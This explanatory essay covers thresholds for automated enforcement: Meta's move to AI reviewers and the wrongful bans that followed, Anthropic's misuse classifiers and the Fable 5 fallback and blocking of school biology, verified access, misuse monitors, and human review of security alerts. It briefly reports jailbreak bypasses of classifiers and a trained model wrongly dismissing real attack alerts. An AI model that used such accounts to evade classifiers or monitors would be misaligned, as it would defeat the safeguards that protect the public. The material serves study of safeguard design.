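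Meta's rule changes also make the comparison harder to interpret. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Meta loosened its hate speech policies at the same time as it changed its enforcement. Posts that are no longer against the rules don't count as mistakes when Meta leaves them up, or as violations when people see them. The measured prevalence of violations can therefore stay flat while users see more of what they used to report.

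If correct removals did fall by more than half and prevalence barely moved in most categories, many of the earlier removals must have prevented few views. Either hardly anyone would have seen those posts, or most of the audience had already seen them. In the cost formula, *eH* would have been low for those posts, making a higher threshold reasonable. This would resemble the result for slower arrhythmias in MADIT-RIT, but the evidence is far weaker because Meta did not randomise, changed several things at once and assessed its own results. Prevalence also counts a view of a mild insult the same as a view of a death threat, so it cannot show whether the views Meta failed to prevent were the harmful ones.

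The precision figures have their own limits. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people label a sample of the content the company acted on, sometimes with a second person to check and a third to settle disagreements. This is much better than counting successful appeals, but the figures cover most enforcement actions rather than all of them. They measure the share of removed content that broke the rules. They do not measure how often Meta wrongly closes an account, which harms the user far more than losing a post. An average can also hide a short fault, such as a bug that Meta says more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

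### Language models in place of reviewers

In March 2026 Meta announced another change, this time to the classifier as well as the threshold. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would take over much of the work of human reviewers. Meta reported in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that in early tests one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The company says it compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the model only after it has consistently done better than current methods.

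By June, language models had replaced people for about half of review requests at Meta, and the company was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Wallace (2026), *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*. Meta says the models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. These figures come from the company's own tests since March, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. One insider told the Financial Times that the models still remove or quietly hide harmless posts, and that there is too little oversight for such a rapid change.

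Both of Meta's figures could be right even if wrongful removals rise, depending on whether "errors" includes violations that the reviewer missed. Suppose people and an AI model each review the same 1,000 posts, half of which break the rules.

| | Human reviewers | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 400 | 440 |
| Violations missed | 100 | 60 |
| Harmless posts removed | 50 | about 70 |
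| All errors | 150 | about 130 |

The model catches 10% more violations and makes 13% fewer errors. If "errors" includes missed violations, removals of harmless posts rise by about 40%, from 50 to about 70, but if it means only wrongful removals, they fall to about 44. Meta's 10% and 13% figures are consistent with either reading.

The tests also don't show how the change affects corrections. According to The Decoder, the models learned from past decisions by human reviewers, so they may repeat those reviewers' mistakes. If a similar model then judges the appeal, it is likely to make the same mistake. The chance of correction, *r*, would then fall and *C* would rise, even if the first decision were more accurate than a person's. Meta says people still make the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account.

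### Users who cannot reach a person

Many users dispute that. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026), which draws on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC News, describes the case of Jasmine Ault of Toronto, who lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts in September 2026. Within minutes of appealing, she learned that her case was closed. She could talk only to chatbots, and nobody told her which rule her Facebook account had broken. A person could hardly have reviewed 20 years of posts with much care in those minutes.

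*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes other users whom the New York Times interviewed. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers until Meta flagged their accounts for fraud and rejected their appeal a week later. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group that celebrates Juneteenth, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and wrote to Meta staff, but got the accounts back only when the newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for explanations and human review of appeals.

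Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, those bans are not evidence against the new models. They still show how large the permanent part of *C* can be when appeals fail. The petition and interviews can't establish the rate of wrongful bans, because people with a grievance chose to come forward and some may have broken the rules.

A quick correction can also come too late. On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Administrators could not get back in for several hours. A 90-minute suspension would usually matter little, but this one came during the event the organisers had been preparing for. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, Wallace reports, it said that its security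 systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and that its automatic protections had wrongly taken the account down.

During Brazil's presidential election that month, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting its accounts, and his opponent's campaign later complained of unfair treatment too. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. It gave the electoral court a list of measures that included human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts. Review this fast lowers *C* where delay does the most damage, while still letting the system act immediately. By early November, the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

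The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, first ruled on a permanent account ban in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). The banned Instagram user had posted images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with the ban. But Meta had not reviewed either threat promptly and acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, so the threats stayed up for a long time. The Board received more than 750 public comments, largely from people who had lost their own accounts. Many said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material, or that no person seemed to have looked at their appeal.

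The Oversight Board also noted that, for severe violations, Meta had no option between banning the user permanently and applying its ordinary system of strikes. The Board suggested that a long suspension with a fixed end may be more proportionate where there are mitigating factors.

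## How do AI companies set automatic blocks on dangerous requests?

Meta had no penalty between its ordinary strikes and a permanent ban, but an AI company can act on a single request and leave the account open. It can refuse to answer, have a weaker model answer instead, or answer now and review the conversation later.

The decision to block a request usually starts with a misuse classifier, a smaller AI system that runs alongside the main model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains how the company trains its own. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that might permit help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with chemical weapons. The company then generates artificial conversations from the rules and trains the classifier on them. The classifier scores the user's message and then the answer as the model writes it, so it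 can stop an answer partway through.

The simplest response to a high classifier score is to refuse the request. Falling back to another model took longer to become standard. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic advised developers to detect blocked requests themselves and retry them with the older Sonnet 4. With Fable 5, Anthropic made switching models automatic in its own chat product.

Anthropic may also temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly break its rules, which in effect lowers the threshold for them. This is sensible if they actually broke the rules, because past misuse raises *p* for the next request. But if the company counts flags as violations, a security tester whose legitimate work keeps triggering the classifier will then trigger it even more often.

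The slowest response is to let the answer through, review the conversation later and close the account if necessary, but by then the user already has the answer. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests, which a classifier that checks one exchange at a time could miss.

Classifiers are only one of several safeguards. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* also covers filtering dangerous material out of training data, training models to refuse, controlling who gets access, and testing models before release.

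### A cheap filter in front of an expensive one

Anthropic's 2025 classifiers stopped 95% of the test attacks that would otherwise have got past the model's training. But they added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. One classifier checked requests and another checked answers, and neither processed the whole exchange.

In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor that replaced the pair with a single classifier, which reads each answer together with the request. People invited to try to get weapons information past both systems found 13 serious weaknesses in the old one in 695,000 attempts and 2 in the new one in 226,000. The new rate is about half the old one, but the numbers are small. If the two systems were equally strong, chance alone would favour the new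 one by this much about a quarter of the time.

Reading whole exchanges increased the computation needed for screening by 50%, so the researchers split the work into two stages. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger classifier, which makes the final decision. The small classifier uses roughly a third as much computation as the large one. If the small one uses 1 unit per exchange and the large one uses 3, screening takes an average of 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units per exchange, compared with 3 if the large one checked everything.

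The first stage can have a low threshold because it only triggers a second check. A false alarm there costs a fraction of a cent, so *C* in the cost formula is close to zero. The researchers set the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from earlier tests. At the second stage, a false alarm blocks a real user, so they set that threshold by the rate of false alarms. They chose the value at which the classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations.

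So the operator in effect limits missed harm at the first stage and wrongful action at the second. The operator can set both limits without estimating *C* or *H*, but together they still imply an estimate, as any cap does. One weakness of the design is that a harmful exchange gets through if either stage misses it. If the first stage catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 90% of those, the system catches about 88%.

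In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a classifier that needs very little computation and reads the main model's internal activity instead of its text. The researchers ran this version on live traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%.

The company's summary calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, while the paper calls it a flag rate on production traffic, which would include correct flags. The difference hardly matters for the inconvenience to users, since at most 5 exchanges in 10,000 are wrongly flagged either way, but it matters a great deal for precision, the share of flags that are correct. Under the paper's description, the system flags 50 exchanges in every 100,000. Only 2% of those flags are correct if 1 exchange in 100,000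 is dangerous and the system catches it, compared with 80% if 40 are dangerous and it catches them all.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final version and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. None of them found a method that worked on every dangerous question in the test. Testers in the paid programme had also found no such method against an earlier two-stage version, but experts outside the programme later got round it with much effort and automated tools. A clean result from a testing programme is therefore weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of hours spent.

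### Fable 5 and its safety margin

These classifiers covered a narrow subject, weapons of mass destruction. Five months later Anthropic applied the same kind of system much more widely.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers that covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead.

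Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to catch requests it knew were probably harmless. The company calls these requests the safety margin and says it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. In the cost formula, this corresponds to a very low threshold. In biology, the company went further and blocked almost everything.

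Early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions. Fallbacks depend on the subject, so they might occur in nearly all of a biologist's sessions and none of a mathematician's. If they were spread at random across 5% of sessions, someone with 20 sessions a week would see at least one in about two weeks out of three.

A small outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, found that the blocking was uneven. It tested Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic exam set, with 15 questions in each of eight subjects.

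| Subject | Questions | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 | 15 |
| Virology | 15 | 11 |
| College chemistry | 15 | 9 |
| College medicine | 15 | 8 |
| Computer security | 15 | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 45 | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

The 43 wrongful blocks (36%) include 11 in virology, a subject the classifier was expected to flag. Without those, the total is 32. The percentage also depends on the mix of subjects in the test, so it is a poor guide to ordinary use. The biology result is much more reliable. If the 15 questions are typical of school biology, the classifier was probably blocking at least four-fifths of such questions at the time.

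Anthropic's stated policy at launch was to block most biology, though the test's write-up calls the result a misfire. The classifier was sorting requests by subject, so recalibrating it would not have helped the biology student. It blocked school biology more often than virology, which seems absurd, but that finding is based on four questions and could be chance.

### Nineteen days without the model

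Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

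Anthropic then tested whether less capable models could do what the bypass had let Fable 5 do. Several, including Opus 4.8 and two from other companies, found the same flaws. Every model the company tried could produce the exploit demonstration, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. These results suggest that stopping Fable 5 from producing it would prevent almost no harm, so *e* is close to zero and the formula gives no reason to block the request at any probability.

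Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier against the technique anyway. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that it also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often, but did not say how much more often. The 99% figure covers only this one known technique, which the classifier should block well because it was trained to do so. It does not measure the share of all dangerous requests that the system stops.

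Anthropic still had a case for the change, because a gap that lets through something harmless may later let through something worse, and the company could not be sure how far this one extended. Bypasses had also become more damaging to the company itself. One that gave an attacker almost nothing had left every customer without its best product for 19 days. An operator facing that kind of penalty has reason to block more than the harm to the public would justify.

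### What the cybersecurity classifiers aim to block

After the relaunch, Anthropic published the categories its cybersecurity classifiers work from.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Block until the company can better identify trustworthy users |
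| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Most of the safety margin is in the third row. Anthropic does not consider these requests very worrying, but it blocks many of them so that fewer high-risk requests get through.

The rules for finding software flaws take effectiveness into account. The company wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but to let it find the rest because defenders need to know about them. Similarly, its draft scale for rating bypasses assigns zero to any bypass that gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide. One worked example is Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A model that revealed it in December 2021, before any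 tool could detect it, would have helped attackers a great deal, but the same output would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

A rule like this needs regular revision. As other models improve, *e* falls for more and more requests, and some blocks that were justified at launch no longer prevent any harm. A classifier trained on last year's list would keep blocking those requests.

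### The August revision

On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the rules to spell out harmless uses, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Most questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework went through after the change. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback, so professional biologists gained little.

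The new classifier is supposed to be better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. If it is, users get fewer wrongful blocks without more missed harm. Raising the threshold on the old classifier would also have reduced fallbacks, but it would have let through the lowest-scoring flagged requests, dangerous or not.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether that happened. Anthropic says it verified that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but gives no number. A classifier that blocks nearly all biology content misses very little that is harmful, so the change could only leave missed harm unchanged or increase it.

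Suppose the old classifier caused 100,000 fallbacks, 10 of them on dangerous requests, and the new one causes 15,000. The reduction is 85% regardless of whether the new classifier misses any dangerous requests or how harmful those requests are. If it still catches all 10, the change is an improvement. If it misses one, the company spares about 85,000 harmless requests a fallback but answers one dangerous request. If each fallback does 1 unit of harm to an honest user, the change is still an improvement only if the missed block would have prevented less than about 85,000 units of harm. That might be true for an ordinary crime, but for a biological weapon, a block with even a small chance of making a difference could prevent far more harm in expectation.

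### Why fallback permits a lower threshold

An honest user loses much less from a slightly weaker answer than from no answer, so fallback lowers *C*. It also lowers *e*, because a malicious user gets a weaker answer instead of none.

Suppose a refusal does 1 unit of harm to an honest user and a fallback does 0.1. A harmful request would do 10,000 units of harm, of which a refusal prevents 50% and a fallback 40%. By the threshold for a partly effective action, refusing is better than answering normally when the chance that the request is harmful is above about 1 in 5,000. A fallback is better than answering normally above about 1 in 40,000. The company can therefore use a fallback on far weaker evidence than it would need for a refusal, as it did with the safety margin.

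On the same figures, refusal is better than fallback when the chance that a request is malicious is above about 1 in 1,100. Compared with fallback, refusal prevents another 1,000 units of harm if the request is malicious, but does another 0.9 units of harm to an honest user. An operator that uses fallback for every flagged request is therefore too lenient with the most suspicious ones, unless the weaker model refuses those by itself.

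In Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful break ran on the fallback model. The blogger paddo (2026) cites this result in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, from the system card for the model, released on 1 September. How much harm the arrangement prevents therefore depends on the second model's safeguards and abilities as well as on the classifier.

The substitute has also improved. By August, Fable 5's biology requests were falling back to Claude Opus 5, which *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes as cheaper than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. For those tasks, a wrongful fallback does the user little or no harm. But the fallback prevents harm only if the substitute is less capable at dangerous tasks, and Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 in biology.

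Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 gives an unusually clean measure of the performance lost to wrongful fallbacks, since they are the same model with different safeguards. According to paddo, Anthropic's figures show Fable 5.1 scoring 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computing tasks, because its cybersecurity safeguards fired on tasks that didn't involve cybersecurity. If the fallback model fails half of the tasks that the stronger one would have solved, a 5.1-point loss means the classifier interrupted roughly one such task in ten. That is a lot for people who use the model for programming, but it would not be visible in an average over all sessions.

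Some wrongful blocks do more damage than an average suggests, because an automated job has nobody at hand to reword the request and can lose its whole result. Fable 5 received the exam questions through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where a flagged question produced an error and no substitute answer. According to the write-up, one such error can halt a larger job in which several AI agents work together. Loukides, a technology writer, complains that the latest safeguards on frontier models are "overly fussy". A tool he had used every day for a couple of months to summarise technology news suddenly stopped working.

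### Can people get the same help elsewhere?

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports a test of 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, gave a prohibited answer 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two less than 1%.

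A malicious user turned away by one of those two could thus have got answers to almost half of the same requests from a free alternative. If those answers were equally useful, blocking would prevent at most 56% of the harm, even before counting second attempts. They may well be less useful, since breaking a rule is easier than doing expert work. So *e* probably varies widely between requests. It is low for routine material and higher for the few things that only the strongest models can do, which supports Anthropic's aim of concentrating on the latter. The safety margin works against that aim, because much of what it catches is help that other models already give.

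### Verified access

A bank's own security consultant and a thief might send identically worded requests to test the bank's defences. No amount of training can enable a classifier to distinguish them from the words alone, but knowing who is asking changes *p* itself.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who send a certain request are malicious, but only 1 in 100,000 among those whose employer and job the company has verified. Under the earlier threshold, the company refuses a request when more than 1 in 5,000 senders are malicious, so it should refuse the general public and answer the verified group. Without verification, it has to treat both groups alike, either refusing 999 honest people for each malicious one or helping everyone.

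Anthropic began offering Mythos to a few chosen partners in June and planned a programme for biologists. By 9 November, when it released new versions of Fable and Mythos, organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Everyone else gets Fable with the strong safeguards.

OpenAI had combined rerouting with verification four months before Fable 5. When it released its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it sent requests that its systems flagged as a cybersecurity risk to the less capable GPT-5.2. Security professionals could keep using the stronger model by verifying their identity. In April, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse fewer security requests, only to verified defenders. Both companies thus use a weaker model for doubtful requests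 and a more permissive one for people they have verified.

Verification has its own errors. A criminal can steal a verified account, and an employee of a respectable laboratory can have bad intentions. Because verified users face a more lenient classifier or none, each such case can do more harm than one among the general public. Honest students and independent researchers may have no organisation to vouch for them, so they stay behind the strict filter, and some are still wrongly blocked after professionals stop complaining.

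### How much misuse gets through?

Fable 5's blocking classifiers did well in tests at launch, according to results Anthropic published. The model made no progress on a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks when nobody tried to evade the safeguards. In an outside partner's test, it complied with none of the harmful single requests. Paid testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way to bypass the safeguards, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial.

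These results come from staged requests. There are figures for fallbacks, but the June, July and August announcements include no estimate of how much real misuse gets past the classifiers.

The closest work since then, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), describes a different safeguard, a monitor that works after the model has answered. It adds a short instruction asking the model to assess the conversation it has just had. The assessment covers whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm is involved, whether the model refused, and how urgently a person should look. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

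On Fable 5, the monitor flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These rates are measured against the stronger classifier's verdicts, so misuse that both miss counts as harmless. A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for automatic blocking. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the monitor would correctly flag 78 conversations in a million and wrongly flag about 10,000. The monitor is much more useful for choosing what to examine next. Since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, though this doesn't show how much misuse those methods miss.

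Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is more encouraging. It covers notable operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, used Fable or Mythos models. The classifiers may be the reason, but Fable 5 was available for only about two of those nine months, and the report can include only misuse that somebody detected. The other operations used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so safeguards on the strongest model did not prevent misuse of weaker ones.

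### The critics and the company's reply

Much of the anger at the launch concerned the hidden limits on AI research, which Anthropic soon made visible. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust. Another critic quoted by Fortune argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific and technological progress and does humanity more harm than good. On this view, the company leaves a large loss out of *C*, the discoveries that people outside the approved organisations would have made.

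Biologists could make the same complaint with more force. They do some of the most valuable work that AI could speed up, and they received most of the wrongful blocks. Even after August, Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development.

Anthropic replies that the realistic alternative was a later release. It argues that narrowing the biology classifier first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months, and that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. This is convincing as a defence of launching at all. Where the fallback worked, a biology student still had Opus 4.8, the model they would have had if Anthropic had waited, and everyone else got a better one. The main exceptions were people whose tools stopped with an error.

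This argument is a much weaker defence of the size of the margin. A third option was to launch with a somewhat narrower block. Comparing the broad and narrower blocks requires the probability that a request inside the margin is harmful and the harm that blocking it would prevent, and Anthropic has published neither. No plausible figures would justify blocking a question about giraffes if the classifier could recognise it as one. Two months later the classifier could recognise most such questions, so the broad block was a result of releasing early and was not permanently necessary.

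### Waiting for better filters

By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay dated 30 November on steps to slow down, that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause would last until Anthropic could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). This pause is separate from Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

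Under the formula for residual harm, a filter that was good enough in June might not be good enough for a stronger model. If the safeguards prevent 95% of the harm from misuse, 5% remains. If a stronger model could do ten times as much harm, the same filter would leave ten times as much harm unprevented, given the same number of attempts. The safeguards would have to prevent 99.5% to keep the remaining harm at its old level. Anthropic could try to get there by widening the safety margin again, but that would affect many honest users, as the June launch showed, and it wouldn't stop harmful requests that the classifier mistakes for clearly safe ones.

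Withholding a model in effect blocks every request from every member of the public, and leaves each of them without whatever the new model does better than the one they already have. Amodei does not say whether the classifiers fell short because they missed too many dangerous requests or because catching more would have meant blocking too many harmless ones. He also gives no date for the end of the pause, which depends on when the classifiers improve.

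## When is it better to wait for a person?

Withholding a model is a drastic way to deal with doubtful requests. Most operators can instead have a person review the doubtful cases before the system acts. This means waiting for more evidence, like waiting for the bank's report before deleting an account. But a reviewer costs money, makes mistakes and may decide after much of the harm has happened.

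### The arguments on each side

Some harm happens before a person could review the case. A defibrillator must act within seconds, and a bank has little longer to approve a card payment. But acting quickly helps only while there is still harm to prevent, and a temporary hold can often prevent it while a person decides. The need for speed therefore justifies mild actions more often than severe ones.

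Volume is another reason to automate. If the payment company spent five minutes on each of its million accounts, it would need about 500 full-time staff. The usual reply is that most accounts are clearly harmless and only a few thousand are suspicious enough to be worth reviewing.

Computers are also more consistent than people. A fixed classifier gives the same file the same score every time, while two reviewers may disagree about it. Consistency makes a system easier to test, because the operator can try a new threshold on last month's cases. But it is only an advantage if the rule is good. The malware classifier that had learned to recognise build tools was consistently wrong about a family of harmless programs.

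The main argument against acting automatically is that one bad rule harms everyone who fits it, while a careless reviewer harms only the people whose cases he handles. Michigan's computer made about 40,000 fraud findings by itself, and a single bug at Discord banned more than 8,000 accounts. An operator who finds a faulty rule can correct it everywhere at once, which is much easier than changing the habits of several hundred reviewers. But this helps only if somebody is looking for faults, and Michigan took almost two years to stop making findings this way.

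A classifier may also lack context. Its data may not show that a customer phoned yesterday to say she was travelling, or that an engineer is using emergency access because of an outage. A person can find these things out, but a reviewer with thirty seconds and the same screen of data has little more to go on than the classifier. Operators can also give the classifier more context. When Canale withheld information about people's roles, working hours and on-call duties from a small Google model that screened security alerts, the share of attacks still visible to staff afterwards fell from 30% to 21%, while the number of false alarms stayed the same.

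When a computer closes an account, it can be hard to tell who is responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets a useful test, which is whether someone can trace the system's behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it. Adding a reviewer does not guarantee that such a person exists. Investigators took part in more than 22,000 of Michigan's fraud findings, and the agency later reversed 44% of those. A manager who chooses the rules, tests them and answers for the results may meet the test better than a clerk who approves 300 cases a day. Legal duties to offer human review don't remove this problem, since either kind of person can fulfil them.

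### What a review is worth

How much these arguments matter depends on how quickly the harm happens and how good the reviewers are. Suppose a review costs *k*, and the reviewer reaches the right decision with probability *a*. Because the review takes time, a suspension that follows it prevents a smaller share of the harm than an immediate one. Call that share the delayed *e*. The expected loss from review is

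*k* + *p*(1 − *a* × delayed *e*)*H* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)*C*

The company always pays for the review. If the account is fraudulent, the company prevents harm only when the reviewer recognises the fraud, and then only the share that can still be prevented after the delay. If the customer is honest, the company loses *C* when the reviewer wrongly judges the account fraudulent.

Suppose a review costs 5 and reviewers are right 95% of the time. Immediate suspension prevents 90% of the harm, and suspension after a review prevents 70%. *H* is 1,000 and *C* is 200, as before.

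| Probability of fraud | Do nothing | Review | Suspend immediately | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 18 | 199 | Do nothing |
| 10% | 100 | 48 | 190 | Review |
| 30% | 300 | 113 | 170 | Review |
| 60% | 600 | 210 | 140 | Suspend |

Review is better than doing nothing when

*p* > [*k* + (1 − *a*)*C*] ÷ [*a* × delayed *e* × *H* + (1 − *a*)*C*]

which is 15 ÷ 675, or about 0.02. Immediate suspension is better than review when

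*p* > (*aC* − *k*) ÷ [*aC* + (*e* − *a* × delayed *e*)*H*]

which is 185 ÷ 425, or about 0.44. Without reviewers, the company would have a single threshold of 18%. With them it has two, and it should send everything between 2% and 44% to a person.

At a 44% probability of fraud, the company should suspend the account automatically, even though the customer is more likely to be honest than not. A wrongful suspension does only a fifth as much harm as a fraud, so waiting for a reviewer would do more harm than it prevents. For a more severe action, review is best over a much wider range. If the harm from a wrongful action is 2,000 instead of 200 and nothing else changes, the company should review every account with a fraud probability between 14% and 89%.

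Slower or less accurate reviewers make the range narrower.

| Reviewers | Accuracy | Delayed effectiveness | Review is best between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 95% | 70% | 2% and 44% |
| Slower | 95% | 30% | 5% and 23% |
| Less accurate | 80% | 70% | 8% and 31% |
| Slower and less accurate | 80% | 30% | 16% and 19% |

Delay mostly lowers the upper threshold, because waiting does the most damage on the most suspicious accounts. Review is never the best choice if reviewers are right less than about 58% of the time, or if they are so slow that suspension prevents less than about 8% of the harm. Holding an account's payments during the review can keep the delayed *e* high, which widens the range again.

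### A simulated security team

Canale compared human review with automatic action in a simulated company that suffered 73 attacks over two days. Only 39 of the attacks set off an alert, so neither approach could stop the other 34. In the first approach, a person reviewed every alert. In the second, a language model classified each alert first. If the model was at least 80% confident that the alert was a real attack, the system immediately isolated the account or computer. The system closed alerts that the model classified as harmless, and a person handled the rest.

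| | A person reviews every alert | The model acts first |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain them | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews a day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic actions a day | none | 16, of which 2 wrongful |

With the model, the company acted about 20 minutes sooner and avoided more than 90% of the reviews, but it contained barely half as many attacks. Whether the speed was worth it depends on how quickly the harm happened. Suppose all attacks do equal harm, and acting after 8.9 minutes prevents 90% of it. The automatic system then prevents more total harm only if waiting 28.7 minutes for a person prevents less than about 48%. That could be true of an intruder who is copying files, but probably not of one who spends days exploring the network.

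Wrongful actions were a secondary problem. About one automatic action in eight affected someone harmless, such as an engineer working on an incident. A stricter threshold helped only slightly. When Canale required 95% confidence, 1.3 of the system's 14 daily actions were still wrongful.

Automation contained fewer attacks because the model also closed real ones as harmless. In separate tests on the same alerts, two Google models closed every alert for 12 and 17 of the 39 detected attacks, so no person would have looked at them. The simulation may overstate the human team's performance, since Canale gives the reviewers realistic delays but reports no mistakes by them. Even so, reviewers would have had to miss nearly half of the attacks they contained to do as badly as the automatic system.

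### Dismissing a case needs a threshold too

Once people are available to review cases, dismissing a case automatically is a decision that can cause harm. Operators tend to overlook this because they worry about the threshold for acting and treat dismissal as the safe default. In the payment example, the company should dismiss an account without review only if the probability of fraud is below 2%.

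Canale's attempt to train a small model shows how easily a system can end up with a very different threshold. In training, the model gained 1 point for closing a false alarm and nothing for sending it to a person. For a real attack, it lost 1 point for closing the alert and gained half a point for sending it to a person. With those rewards, closing an alert earns more points on average than sending it to a person whenever the probability of an attack is below 40%.

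The rewards were meant to produce a careful model. Before training with them, the model closed 36% of alerts about real attacks of types it had never seen. Afterwards it closed between 43% and 86%, depending on the run. Canale thinks the rewards may explain the increase but could not confirm it. A penalty five times as large, which lowers the break-even probability to 15%, reduced the share of these alerts that the model closed in one run and slightly raised it in another.

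Limiting what the model could dismiss worked better. In Canale's recommended system, the riskiest alerts go straight to staff without passing through the model, and the model can close any other alert only if it is at least 90% confident. Over three simulated periods, the system detected 127 of 209 attacks. Staff would have seen 102 of those regardless of the model's output. The other 25 depended on the model, Gemini 4, which dismissed none of them while reducing false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new periods, it dismissed four attacks.

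Besides the limits, it helped that this system linked events across accounts and computers, so an attack usually set off several alerts. The model closed 109 alerts that showed part of a real attack, but in the first three periods every one of those attacks still had another alert open. An operator that gets only one alert per case would not have this protection.

### Choosing which cases people see

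In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) studied how to place two thresholds when staff can review only a fixed number of cases. They simulated 10,000 cases at a time and measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if precision and the detection rate are both high. When people reviewed 20% of cases, the best pair of thresholds gave an F1 of about 0.93. Each additional review helped less than the one before. Precision rose quickly with a small amount of review and then levelled off, while the detection rate improved more slowly.

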